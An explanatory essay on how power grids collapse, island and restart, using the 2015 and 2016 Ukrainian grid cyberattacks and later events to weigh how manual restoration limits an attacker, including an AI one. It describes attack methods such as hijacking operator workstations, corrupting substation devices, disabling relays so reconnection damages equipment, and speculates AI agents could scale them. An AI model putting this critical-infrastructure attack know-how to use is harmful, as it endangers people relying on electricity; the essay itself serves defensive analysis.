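# Power islands, black start and manual restoration as limits on an AI cyberattack on the electricity grid

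## How a power grid collapses, splits and restarts

An electricity grid is a network of power stations, lines and substations that must produce as much power as its customers use at every moment. Grid engineers put most of their effort into keeping that balance, but they also plan for losing it. Parts of the grid can separate and run alone, dead parts can restart without outside power, and staff can work the switches by hand. Engineers developed these three fallback measures for storms, faulty equipment and human error, but the measures also help determine how many people lose power, and for how long, after a successful cyberattack. This applies whether the attacker is a state's hackers or an AI system acting for people or for itself.

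A useful measure of an outage is person-hours without power, which is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours each is without electricity. An outage that hits 100,000 people for ten hours comes to one million person-hours, and so does one that hits a million people for one hour. By this measure, an attacker who switches off a whole city causes a fairly small outage if staff can restore power within the hour.

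### Frequency, inertia and the devices that disconnect things

Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The spinning generators in conventional power stations set this frequency, and all those in a connected region turn in step. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) compares them to wheels joined by chains. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the extra energy comes from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the stations produce too much, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency therefore shows how closely generation matches demand.

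Inertia is the energy stored in those spinning generators, and it slows any change of frequency after a disturbance. It lasts a few seconds at most, which is usually long enough for the governors at other power stations to detect the fall in frequency and open their valves, letting in more steam or water. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries mostly connect through inverters, which are power electronics and contribute no inertia of their own. But inverters can respond many times faster than a steam valve, so Denholm and colleagues conclude that they reduce both the supply of inertia and the need for it.

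If the governors cannot stop the fall in frequency, the next defence is load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers so that demand does not exceed generation. This happens automatically at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas, both about one per cent below the normal 60 Hz.

Protective relays, which work alongside load shedding, are devices that disconnect equipment when they measure dangerous current, voltage or frequency. Disconnecting equipment causes an outage, but without relays a disturbance could wreck generators and transformers. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, cites the US Department of Energy's estimate that a large transformer takes a year or longer to procure. A restart within hours or days is possible only because the equipment survives.

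### How a cascade runs

The same relays can also spread a blackout. In a cascade, each loss of a line or generator overloads or destabilises others, faster than operators can react. It typically starts with something small, such as a line touching a tree. The relay disconnects that line, and its power shifts at once onto the remaining lines. If one of those was already near its limit, its relay disconnects it too.

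After a few such losses, power swings back and forth across the grid, with low voltage and high current on healthy lines. Stockton, drawing on the official investigation of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, explains that common types of relay cannot distinguish these readings from a short circuit, so they disconnect healthy lines as well. Generators then trip (disconnect themselves) to avoid damage, which leaves the grid shorter of power.

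On 9 November 1965, a cascade of this kind cut off power to 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada within 20 minutes, according to *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019). Relays on lines out of a hydroelectric plant in Ontario were set too low, which helped cause the cascade even though the grid had not been attacked or damaged.

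Once enough lines have opened, the grid splits into islands. An island is a part of the grid that is electrically separate from the rest and must balance its own generation and demand. In a cascade, the islands' boundaries depend on which lines happened to open, so one island may contain a large dam and few customers, and another a city and hardly any power stations. Most islands that form this way black out within minutes, and those that survive do so mostly by luck.

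In a planned island, by contrast, staff have prepared the boundaries, control and demand cuts in advance. The smallest common version is the microgrid, a small group of customers and generators, such as a hospital campus or a military base, that can disconnect from the grid and supply itself.

### An island that is short of power

A short calculation shows how little time an island has. Engineers use the swing equation for the rate at which frequency changes just after a disturbance:

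df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is generation minus demand. S is the combined rating of the generators, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. HS is therefore the stored energy, and the 2 appears because that energy is proportional to the square of the machines' speed.

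Suppose an island has 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand but only 800 MW of generation, with H = 4 seconds and S = 1,000 MVA. The shortfall is 200 MW, so the frequency at first changes by 60 × (−200) / (2 × 4 × 1,000) = −1.5 Hz per second. At that rate, it falls from 60 Hz to the load-shedding threshold of 59.5 Hz in a third of a second. No operator can act in that time, and a steam valve can do little.

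Most of the four seconds of stored energy can't be used, because generators start to disconnect if the frequency falls much below 59.5 Hz. At 59.5 Hz, the machines have released less than two per cent of that energy.

Shedding 200 MW of demand brings ΔP to zero and stops the fall. If the relays and breakers need another 0.2 seconds to act, the frequency settles at about 59.2 Hz and stays there until someone finds a little more generation or sheds a little more demand. (The equation holds only for the first moments. Afterwards governors respond, and motors draw slightly less as they slow.)

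Suppose a million people live on this island and each uses the same amount of power. Shedding a fifth of the demand for six hours leaves 200,000 of them without electricity, which adds up to 1.2 million person-hours without power. If the shedding fails and the island collapses, leaving everyone without power for a day, the total is 24 million person-hours, or twenty times as much. These numbers are invented, but an uncontrolled collapse can be that much worse than a controlled cut.

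The equation also shows that the same loss of generation makes frequency fall much faster on an island than in a large grid. In an interconnection with 500,000 MVA of generators and the same H, losing 200 MW would lower the frequency by only 0.003 Hz per second, which hardly anyone would notice, whereas on the island it is an emergency. Separation keeps out disturbances from neighbouring grids, but it also removes their inertia and spare power. A planned island can partly compensate because its designers can draw the boundary around roughly matching generation and demand and decide beforehand which customers to disconnect.

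Load shedding also has limits, because it corrects a shortage of generation and some collapses have other causes. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the problem was excessive voltage, and automatic load shedding did not prevent the blackout.

### Black start, step by step

Restarting a grid after a total blackout is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans, fuel equipment and controls all draw power, and most generators need some current to create the magnetic field inside them. Normally that power comes from the grid. Gracia and colleagues recount that during the 1965 blackout many utilities had stations they could neither shut down safely nor restart quickly, because hardly anyone had considered that a station on a large network might lose its outside supply.

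The remedy was a black start, which means restarting a dead grid, or part of one, without power from outside. Before a black start can begin, operators have to find out which breakers are open, which lines are damaged and which plants are fit to run. They may not know this right after a collapse.

They then call on a black-start unit, a generator or battery that can start without grid power and is assigned to begin a restoration. At a hydroelectric plant, a small diesel generator might power the controls and open the gates, letting water turn the turbines. Dams suit the job because the water is already in place and needs no preparation. Hydroelectric turbines make up about 40% of the units that US operators maintain and test for black start, compared with about 10% of the country's generating capacity. Gas turbines are also common, but they depend on a pressurised gas pipeline, and the compressors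 that maintain the pressure often run on electricity.

Staff next prepare the cranking path, the line along which a black-start unit sends power to start the next power station. They set the switches to isolate this route from everything else, then energise it piece by piece. The amount of power needed at the far end depends heavily on the station being started. The percentages and restart times below come from Gracia and colleagues, and the megawatt figures are calculated from them.

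| Type of plant | Start-up power as share of capacity | Start-up power for a 500 MW plant | Typical time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7–8% | 35–40 MW | Several days |
| Coal and other steam plants | 7–8% | 35–40 MW | Many hours |
| Gas turbine | 1.5–2% | 7.5–10 MW | Under an hour |
| Hydroelectric | 0.5–1% | 2.5–5 MW | Under an hour |

Operators therefore have to choose the order in which to restart power plants. A big steam plant can restore much of the grid once it is running, but it first needs a substantial supply of power and then takes hours to heat up.

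Meanwhile, a turbine cannot run steadily with nothing to supply, so operators reconnect demand in blocks, often one neighbourhood feeder at a time. Each block lowers the frequency. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a common rule of thumb that each block should be less than 5% of the generating capacity online. With H = 4 seconds again, a 5% step makes the frequency fall at first by about 0.4 Hz per second, so the governors have a little over a second to respond before it reaches 59.5 Hz. The paper also notes that the rule ignores how much inertia is online and whether batteries can help, so it can be too cautious or too risky, depending on the situation. In the paper's simulations of a small test grid, well-timed charging and discharging of storage shortened the restoration and kept frequency within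 limits.

Customers also draw more power than usual when supply returns after a long outage, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all need to run at once, and every motor takes a burst of current as it starts. Gracia and colleagues put the load at up to ten times the normal level for two to four seconds, then up to twice the normal level, easing off over about half an hour. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) gives a range of minutes to hours for the later phase. A district that normally uses 10 MW might therefore draw 20 MW after the initial spike and take half an hour or more to return to normal. An operator who plans for 10 MW can lose the island and have to start again from the black-start unit.

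If the dark area is large, restoring it from a single starting point takes too long, so operators start several black-start units in different places and grow several islands at once. They eventually have to join these islands, which is safe only if the islands' voltage, frequency and phase match at the point where they meet. Phase is the position of each wave in its cycle, and two islands can both run at 60 Hz while one peaks as the other bottoms out. Staff adjust the generators until all three are within tolerance, then close the breaker between the islands. If they close it on a bad match, large currents surge between the islands, which may damage a generator or cause the relays to split the islands again.

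Batteries and solar plants could in time take over some of this work. Most inverters follow the wave of a grid that is already running, so they cannot restart a dead one. A grid-forming inverter lets a battery or solar plant set voltage and frequency itself. According to *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025), an inverter fit for black start has to establish a voltage on its own, start supplying customers without exceeding its limits and provide a steady reference for other power sources to join. Starting the motors at the next power station is a particular problem because they can draw an initial current that typical inverters may be unable to supply, according to *Black Start*, an overview from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. Stockton thinks the benefits for restarting a large grid are years away.

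### Outside-in restoration

Utilities avoid black start when they can. They usually use outside-in restoration, which re-energises a dark area from neighbouring areas that still have power. Crews close the lines at the edge and work inwards. They still have to manage surges and switch carefully, but the neighbouring grid supplies the start-up power and its inertia absorbs most of the shock. Connecting a 20 MW block of load is a 5% step for a newly started 400 MW island, but has practically no effect on an interconnection of hundreds of thousands of megawatts.

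Larger blackouts therefore tend to last longer. While some neighbours still have power, operators can draw on it to restore their own grid. If an entire interconnection is dark, they have to rebuild the grid from small, fragile islands. Stockton expects this to take weeks in the United States, and longer if an attacker keeps interfering. His estimate is a judgement because, he says, utilities in the continental United States have never had to restore power by black start. Their long experience with hurricanes is nearly all of outside-in restoration.

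Islands that survive the first collapse keep the power on for all or some of their customers, and they can supply power to restart the rest of the grid.

### Working without the control system

The description so far assumes that operators can monitor the grid and switch it remotely. They do both through the control system, which consists of computers, networks and field devices and is often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) or operational technology. A cyberattack may leave them without it just when they need it.

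When operators lose the control system, they can no longer switch equipment remotely. They also lose live readings of voltage and current, and therefore the software that uses scattered measurements to estimate the condition of the whole grid and test what would happen if one more line failed. They are left with manual operation, in which staff switch equipment on site and report by voice.

FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, the grid reliability body, examined whether utilities could restore a blacked-out grid this way (FERC, 2017). All eight companies in the study expected that they could. Their black-start units and the next power stations in line could start without the central control system, and crews could join islands without it. To get the frequency, the control room would telephone the power stations, where staff can read it off their own equipment. The analysis software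 matters little early on because engineers can calculate the first steps in advance.

The companies also expected everything to take longer, especially the later stages, when many people have to coordinate each step. Crews would have to drive to substations, read the meters and stay near a phone. One company had sorted its substations into those it would staff around the clock, those a crew would visit on a set route and those it would inspect only if needed. Others planned to call in line and construction workers who do not normally monitor substations.

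Communications were a greater concern, because mobile networks may be overloaded in a large blackout and satellite phones may run short of capacity if everyone uses them at once. The backup batteries at substations, which are needed for restoration, can also run out if restoration is slow.

These findings are encouraging but should be discounted somewhat, because the eight companies were volunteers that FERC had picked partly for their competence. FERC's staff also relied on plans, discussions and site visits, and nobody tested the plans by blacking out a region. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), a reference document from the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), compares operating without those systems to running on a spare tyre.

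The scenarios that FERC lists also mostly concern control systems that are offline or only partly working. A system that still runs but cannot be trusted is arguably worse. If the screen shows a breaker as open, an operator can't be sure that it is, and the safe response is to send someone to look. Somebody first has to decide to stop relying on the system, and staff then have to treat it much like a missing one until they have checked enough of the equipment.

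### Electrical disturbances and malware spread differently

An island forms when every power line across its boundary is open. Power swings and frequency disturbances outside the island then cannot spread into it. But computers on the two sides may still share a data network, a software supplier or a maintenance contractor, and opening breakers does not remove those connections. Stockton, whose study argues for large planned islands, writes, "Islanding cannot prevent the lateral movement of malware between utilities."

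Staff can also cut the data connections, a separate decision that makes it harder for operators to coordinate. This stops malware from spreading further, but it does not help if the malware is already on both sides of the boundary, where it may act on a timer without needing a connection.

In a cascade, each failure causes the next, so a gap in the right place ends the sequence. When an attacker has planted the same malware in many places, the failures share a cause and do not depend on one another. If a grid splits into ten islands and the attacker has access to equipment in three of them, separation may well save the other seven, but it may save none if all ten use the same compromised equipment. Stockton warns that shared flaws could in this way produce the equivalent of a cascade across islands with no electrical connection between them. How well islands protect a grid therefore depends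 a good deal on how many utilities an attacker can get into beforehand, which AI could change.

Malware also complicates the restart. The companies in FERC's study said that if a cyberattack had disabled their control systems and they were not sure they had fixed the cause, they might restore their areas as separate islands, so that a second failure would not black out all of them at once. This is sensible, but it prolongs the period in which each island has little inertia and cannot import power from its neighbours. If an island is short of generation, some of its customers stay disconnected throughout that period.

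How long that period lasts depends on how quickly utilities can clean up their systems. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) judged that recovery from a cyberattack would in most cases be quicker than recovery from a well-executed physical attack, because there is less to rebuild. It made an exception for widespread infection. Utilities might then have to reinstall software on many systems, and malware set to act later could disrupt them again. If that happened during a black start, operators could have to start again from the first generator.

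## Ukraine 2015: power restored by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. The companies restored supply within about six hours by sending technicians to the substations to switch equipment by hand. Manual operation deserves much of the credit it usually gets for the recovery, but the attackers had also left the companies a grid that was fairly easy to restore.

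Most public knowledge of the attack comes from two American accounts. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) is by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) is an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. ICS-CERT relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence itself, though it found that the interviews and documents agreed. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in a note added to CISA's public version of the alert.

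### How the attackers cut the power

The three companies distribute electricity in the Ivano-Frankivsk and Chernivtsi regions of western Ukraine and in the area around Kyiv. They run the local lines and substations that carry power from the national transmission grid to homes and businesses. The attackers appear to have entered the companies' networks more than six months before the attack, which gave them time to learn three different control systems.

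*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper by engineers at a maker of protective relays, gives a timeline of the attack. The attackers opened the first breaker at 3:30 p.m. They started on the second company a minute later and on the third at about 4 p.m. The whole attack took roughly an hour.

The attackers worked mostly through the operators' own workstations. The operators could see their cursors moving but could not use their keyboards and mice. At one company, staff disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. Staff then shut down the whole control system, and then remote access to the network. One company cut remote access while the attack was still running, but only in time to save a single substation.

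Accounts differ on how many substations lost power. SANS and E-ISAC give at least 27 across the three companies and suspect there were more, which is almost certainly right because they also report that the Kyiv company alone lost 30. ICS-CERT puts the total at over 50. Whitehead and colleagues estimate that the companies lost more than 130 MW of demand, about a quarter of the output of a 500 MW power station. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low.

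### How they delayed the recovery

An operator with a working control room can close a breaker again in moments, so the attackers also tried to disable the control rooms.

The attackers corrupted the software in devices that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment. Neither field staff nor the manufacturer could repair them, so the companies had to replace them. Even with a working control-room computer, an operator could not have closed the breakers at those substations remotely. The attackers also erased computers at all three companies and changed passwords on important systems.

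The attackers had also arranged for the backup power supplies of some computer and telephone equipment to switch off during the outage. One control centre lost its backup power this way at 6 p.m., according to the news investigation *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016). The centre's staff had been able to watch the attack until then, but now they could not see the state of their network at all.

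The attackers flooded call centres with thousands of automated calls, so customers could not get through to report outages. SANS and E-ISAC think the purpose was probably to frustrate customers. According to Whitehead and colleagues, the Kyiv company later said the calls had also slowed its response, because its screens were down and it needed customers to tell it where the power was off. At one company the attackers also disabled the internal telephone server, which cut off headquarters from regional offices and substations. This was potentially more serious, since manual operation depends on people reporting by voice.

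### The restoration

The companies eventually took their control systems offline and switched to manual operation, which Whitehead and colleagues describe as the only way to restore power. Technicians drove to the substations and worked the breakers on site. The Kyiv company's 30 substations were back after three hours, and the other affected customers waited up to six hours.

Crews could work this quickly because the attack had hit only the distribution companies. The transmission grid above them still had power, so crews could reconnect a neighbourhood by closing the right breakers. This was the simplest form of outside-in restoration, with no need to find a black-start unit, energise a cranking path or match the frequency of two islands.

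ICS-CERT does not explain how the company that had lost its internal telephones coordinated with crews at its substations. Mobile phones seem most likely, and would have been a reasonable choice that evening because most of the country still had power. They would be less reliable in a large blackout, as the companies in FERC's study warned.

Recovering the control systems took far longer than restoring the power. On 7 March 2016, nearly eleven weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations". Sobczak and Behr found that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

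This gap between hours and months is the best evidence for the usual lesson. If the companies had been unable to switch equipment on site, customers would have had to wait for new devices and rebuilt computers. A one-week wait for all 225,000 customers would have totalled 37.8 million customer-hours, 28 times the maximum for the actual outage if nobody waited longer than six hours. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of manual operation, because almost any utility would find someone to close a breaker by hand within a week. But it shows why an attacker who can disable a control system for months does not necessarily cause a months-long outage. Manual operation also worked a year later, when the Ukrainian grid company Ukrenergo began restoring power 30 minutes after another attack, according to Slowik (2018).

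### How large the outage was

If every customer had lost power for the full six hours, the outage would have come to 225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours. The true figure is probably lower. The Kyiv company first reported about 80,000 customers affected, and its substations were off for three hours. Taking those numbers at face value and allowing six hours for the other 145,000 customers gives 1.11 million. (Sobczak and Behr say only that the blackout lasted less than six hours "in most places", so a few customers may have waited longer.)

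A customer is an account, which may belong to a family, a shop or a factory. Some later summaries report the number of customers as the number of people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*, for example, lists more than 230,000 residents as affected, which is probably much too low.

One early figure, by contrast, is too high. ESET (2016), a security company, reported that around half the homes in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which has 1.4 million people, had lost power. That would be some 700,000 people. But if 80,000 of the accounts that lost power were around Kyiv, at most 145,000 were left for the two western companies together. Even if all of those were in Ivano-Frankivsk, each account would have had to supply nearly five people.

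If each account served an average of 2.5 people, the attack affected about 560,000 people and caused at most 3.4 million person-hours without power. This is about a seventh of the 24 million person-hours in the earlier invented example, where an island of a million people lost power for a day.

Each hour without power also did little harm. Sobczak and Behr note that temperatures in much of the country reached the fifties Fahrenheit (10–15 °C) that day, in a month that is normally close to freezing. Hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators, and many people were used to power cuts. The same number of person-hours without power could have been much more dangerous in a hard frost.

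### Would it work at a more automated utility?

According to ICS-CERT, the Ukrainian companies had no plan for attackers using their control systems against them, but their experience of manual operation let them recover quickly. ICS-CERT concludes that American infrastructure needs a comprehensive plan for this situation because it generally relies more on automation.

The companies' experience and the limits of the attack both helped. The attackers ruined communication devices and computers but left the transformers, lines and breakers in working order, and they did not touch the transmission grid. Skilled crews would have been much less useful if the attackers had disabled either that equipment or the transmission grid. A technician at a substation with no incoming power can only prepare and wait, and a replacement for a failed transformer may take a year to arrive. A less practised workforce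 would probably still have restored supply after the same attack, but more slowly.

The Ukrainian grid was also a little more automated than the contrast with the American one suggests. SANS and E-ISAC observe that the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated their distribution systems enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. They had added remote control without losing the ability to work by hand, so automation need not weaken this fallback. It does so if a utility removes the local controls, cuts its field staff or stops practising manual operation because remote switching is cheaper.

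It is hard to tell how much American utilities have come to rely on automation. ICS-CERT's remark on the subject is a general judgement, with no figures on field staff, training or substations that lack local controls. FERC's study is more reassuring, but it is based on the plans of eight companies that volunteered. A more informative measure would be how long an ordinary utility takes to get qualified people to a few dozen substations at once, without warning, on a winter night.

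To operate the grid manually, crews need controls and meters that work on site, a way to talk to the control room without the compromised network, and backup power that an intruder cannot switch off remotely. Relays have to keep protecting lines and transformers after staff cut the network connection, and Whitehead and colleagues recommend choosing relay settings with this in mind. They also advise utilities to keep system drawings and written restoration procedures, and to practise using them.

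Spare parts matter more in the months afterwards. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that utilities work out how many spare devices they would need and arrange to borrow from one another. They also advise utilities that cannot replace parts quickly to prepare to run the system as separate islands that staff can recover sooner. Borrowing works when an attack hits three companies, but it would help less if dozens of utilities lost the same model of device in the same week.

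### Crews as the limit

Staffing has the same weakness. A rough estimate of the time to restore a set of substations is

time = substations × hours per visit / crews

where a visit includes the drive, the checks and the switching. If each visit takes an hour, restoring 30 substations in three hours, as the Kyiv company did, requires ten crews. The same ten crews would need 30 hours for 300 substations. The one-hour visit is an assumption, and a real utility would restore its most important substations first, which would bring most customers back sooner than the last visit suggests. Even so, restoration time grows in proportion to the number of substations unless the utility can find more people.

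After power is restored, staff have to keep operating the substations without remote control. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks. Fifty substations would need about 210 people, before allowing for holidays or illness. Utilities need fewer people if crews visit the less important sites on a route, as one of FERC's companies planned, but the work may go on for months.

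Labour also limited the attackers. ICS-CERT attributes the breaker operations to several people working remotely. Whitehead and colleagues found no sign of automation, since the cursors moved as they do when a person is using the mouse. They think the attackers needed a team to hit at least 17 local dispatch centres in so short a time. AI agents might remove much of this constraint. The attacker would still need access to every additional utility and would have to learn how each control system worked, but could then open breakers at ten times as many substations without ten times as many people. The utilities would need ten times as many crews to close those breakers by hand in the same time.

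## Ukraine 2016: an attack that may have targeted the restoration

Late on 17 December 2016, hackers cut off power to part of Kyiv by attacking a single transmission substation near the city. Power returned in just over an hour. The attackers' tool for disabling protective relays failed, but it may have been the most important part of their plan. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers expected staff to restore power quickly by hand, as utility staff had done in the 2015 outage, and wanted them to damage their own equipment by doing so.

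### A larger target and a shorter outage

A transmission substation feeds many smaller ones, so the attackers could cut off more demand at this one site than at the 50 or more distribution substations they had hit in 2015. News reports at the time put the loss at about 200 MW, compared with an estimated 130 MW or more the year before. But attacking a single site made the restoration easier, because Ukrenergo, the national grid company, had only one place to visit. Its staff began restoring power by hand after half an hour.

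The number of people who lost power is less clear. UC Santa Cruz (2024) gives a fifth of Kyiv's citizens, which would be about 580,000 people in a city of 2.9 million. If each was without power for an hour and a quarter, the total was about 725,000 person-hours, roughly a fifth of the upper estimate for 2015. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a review of standards and research, gives 225,000 customers, but that is the usual figure for the 2015 attack and may be a mix-up.

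Slowik himself, in *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), called the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done.

### Malware that operated the breakers

On 12 June 2017, ESET (2017) published an analysis of the malware, which it named Industroyer. Dragos, which had spent four days checking ESET's findings, published its own report, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, at the same time and used that name for the malware. ESET thought it "highly probable" that the attackers had used the malware in Kyiv, partly because it was set to activate on the day of the outage. Dragos had high confidence that they had used it there.

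In 2015, the attackers opened the breakers by moving the cursors on operators' screens, but in 2016 the malware sent the commands itself, in the standard formats that grid equipment uses. ESET points out that the attackers did not need to find a flaw in those formats, because engineers had designed them decades earlier for isolated networks without building in security.

The malware also made it harder to restore power from the control room. According to Dragos, it could reopen a breaker each time an operator closed it, and could make breakers appear closed on the screen when they were open. Another component erased files so that computers would not start. Staff would then have to send a crew to the substation, cut its data connections and switch the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015. Dragos expected this to take a few hours.

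Dragos described a second possible use, in which the malware would cause protective equipment to isolate a substation from the grid. It called this islanding, though a substation with no generation of its own would lose power. Dragos thought that attacking several substations this way at once might cause outages lasting a few days, but "not weeks or more".

Automation reduced the labour needed to carry out the attack but not to prepare it, and the malware was reusable. Dragos judged that attackers could use it immediately elsewhere in Europe and in parts of the Middle East and Asia, and in North America after minor adaptation.

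### What the relay tool was for

A protective relay may monitor a circuit for years before a fault occurs, and must then respond instantly and correctly, according to a 1962 textbook quoted in *Resetting Protection System Complexity* (Schweitzer and Whitehead, 2019). A disabled relay therefore does no damage by itself, and staff may not notice that it has stopped working until they reconnect the circuit and something goes wrong.

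ESET found a tool in 2017 that could make one manufacturer's relays stop responding. Dragos had no copy at the time and could not confirm ESET's description. It noted that the manufacturer had released a patch for the underlying flaw in July 2015, 17 months before the attack. Dragos also believed the flaw stopped the whole relay, including its protective functions, not just its communications.

Slowik's 2019 paper, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, argued that this tool was central to the attack. In his account, the attackers opened the breakers and tried to erase files that staff needed for recovery. They also tried to disable the relays, so that lines and transformers would have no protection against excessive current when power returned. Staff who could not see the state of the grid and wanted to end the blackout quickly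 would then close the breakers by hand. A surge could damage the equipment, which the utility would have to repair or replace before restoring supply.

The malware's code is good evidence of what its components could do but weaker evidence of why the attackers included them, and analysts have explained the relay tool in at least three ways. In 2017, Dragos treated it as a way to widen the outage, because more of the grid may disconnect when relays fail to contain a fault. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* interprets it as a way to delay recovery by preventing automatic restoration and complicating manual restoration. Slowik thinks it was meant to cause physical damage.

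The order of events favours Slowik's explanation over the first. Dragos's summary of his paper describes the attack on the relays as the final phase, after the attackers had interrupted the power. With the breakers open, no current flows through the disconnected equipment, so disabling its relays has no effect until somebody reconnects it. An attacker who only wanted a wider blackout would gain little by disabling them at that stage.

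The order does not rule out that the attackers only wanted to delay restoration, however, since an unresponsive relay gives a crew one more problem to diagnose. They may also have been testing their tools, as some experts suspected in 2017, and may not have cared much what happened to this substation. Dragos itself calls physical damage only the "most-likely" intention, which seems about right.

### Why it failed, and whether it could have worked

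The tool contained programming errors and did not disable the relays. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems at Ukrenergo but reached fewer than they intended, according to SecurityWeek. The errors had little to do with the defenders' work, and a more careful attacker might not make them.

Even a working tool might not have damaged anything. Engineers expect a surge when they re-energise equipment and design the equipment to withstand it. Damage would usually also require a short circuit or some other abnormal condition, and any backup protection would have to fail. Slowik acknowledges that other safeguards could have prevented the damage.

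A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

expected failures = items reconnected without their relays × chance of a dangerous fault × chance that backup protection fails

As an example with invented percentages, suppose crews reconnect 50 lines and transformers whose relays are disabled. If 2% of them have a dangerous fault and the backup fails one time in ten, the expected number that break is 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1, so most such attacks would break nothing. If an attacker could do the same to 5,000 items, the expected number would be ten. An attack that would probably fail at one substation could therefore still be dangerous across a continent.

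Dragos noted in 2017 that utilities use many types of digital relay, each with different configurations, and that disabling them at scale would require "a significant investment" by the attacker. A capable AI could weaken this defence if it greatly reduced the work of studying each type.

### Checking before reconnecting

Utilities learned from the 2015 attack to get crews to substations quickly. Because of the possibility Slowik describes, crews also need to know whether the relays work before they close a breaker. Testing relays takes time, and a technician who can operate a breaker may not be qualified to do it.

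By the crew formula from the 2015 case, ten crews would need three hours to visit 30 substations. Adding two hours of relay checks to each visit would raise that to nine hours. The six-hour delay would harm people without power, so the checks are worthwhile only if they prevent enough damage.

Let N be the number of people waiting, and t the number of hours by which the check delays them. Let p be the amount by which it lowers the chance of serious damage, and suppose that such damage would leave M people without power for T hours. Checking reduces the expected person-hours without power if

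p × M × T > N × t

Using the estimate that 580,000 people lost power in Kyiv, a one-hour check before reconnecting adds 580,000 person-hours without power. If damage left 50,000 people without power for 30 days, or 720 hours, it would add 36 million person-hours. The check is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such damage by more than about 1.6 percentage points. Crews should reconnect without it after an ordinary storm, when the risk of sabotaged relays is practically zero, but they have good reason to check first after an attack on the control system.

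An attacker can also gain from a failed attempt. Once utilities know that someone has tried to disable relays, they have to allow for that possibility in later attacks, which slows restoration even when the relays are fine.

Preparation can shorten the delay. Dragos recommends keeping and testing offline backups of relay settings and other engineering files. Without a trusted copy of the settings to compare the relay with, a crew may have to wait for an engineer who knows how that substation should work. Dragos also recommends exercises in which staff operate substations by hand while they recover the control system and collect evidence of the attack.

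### When equipment breaks

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, showed in the Aurora test that switching alone can destroy a machine. They reconnected a 2.25 MW diesel generator to the grid out of phase, which shook it violently. Within minutes the generator was smoking and unusable.

The Aurora engineers were testing a generator, whereas the Kyiv attackers had access to a transmission substation. The damage in Aurora came from a phase mismatch, not from the missing protection against excessive current that Slowik describes. The generator was also tiny compared with those in a large power station. But in both cases the danger comes at reconnection, which is also when manual operation restores supply.

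Dragos estimated in 2017 that attacks with this malware would cause outages of hours or perhaps days. In 2019, according to SecurityWeek, Dragos wrote that the 2016 outage might have stretched to "months or longer" if restoring power without protection had damaged transmission equipment. The estimates are compatible because the first assumes that the equipment survives.

A utility may wait a year or more for a large transformer, and a year is about 7,000 times as long as the Kyiv outage. The loss of supply would usually be much shorter than the wait, because operators can often reroute power or install a spare. A utility with three suitable spares might replace three failed transformers within weeks, but replacing a fourth could mean waiting for a factory to build one. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, so a spare from another utility may have the wrong voltages for the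 site.

### The attacks of 2022

Two more attacks of this kind followed the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, hackers tried to use Industroyer2, a successor to the Kyiv malware, against a Ukrainian energy company. Defenders found it before it could cut off the power. UC Santa Cruz describes the operation as an attempt to combine cyber and physical attacks on the grid.

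An attack in October 2022 did interrupt supply. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence institute RUSI, attributes it to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. Dragos had already linked the Kyiv attackers to Sandworm. Hurel writes that the unit coordinated the power cuts with missile strikes and then used malware to erase data.

The missiles could damage equipment, which the relay tool had failed to do in 2016. They also made manual operation more dangerous, since a crew may be unable to drive to a substation during an air raid. Missile damage makes it hard to say how much of an outage the hackers caused.

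### Caracas, 3 January 2026

The same difficulty arises with the blackout in Caracas during the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Many early accounts described it as a cyberattack. There is strong evidence that American forces used cyber operations in the raid, and that someone physically damaged the grid. The evidence that hackers cut the power is much weaker.

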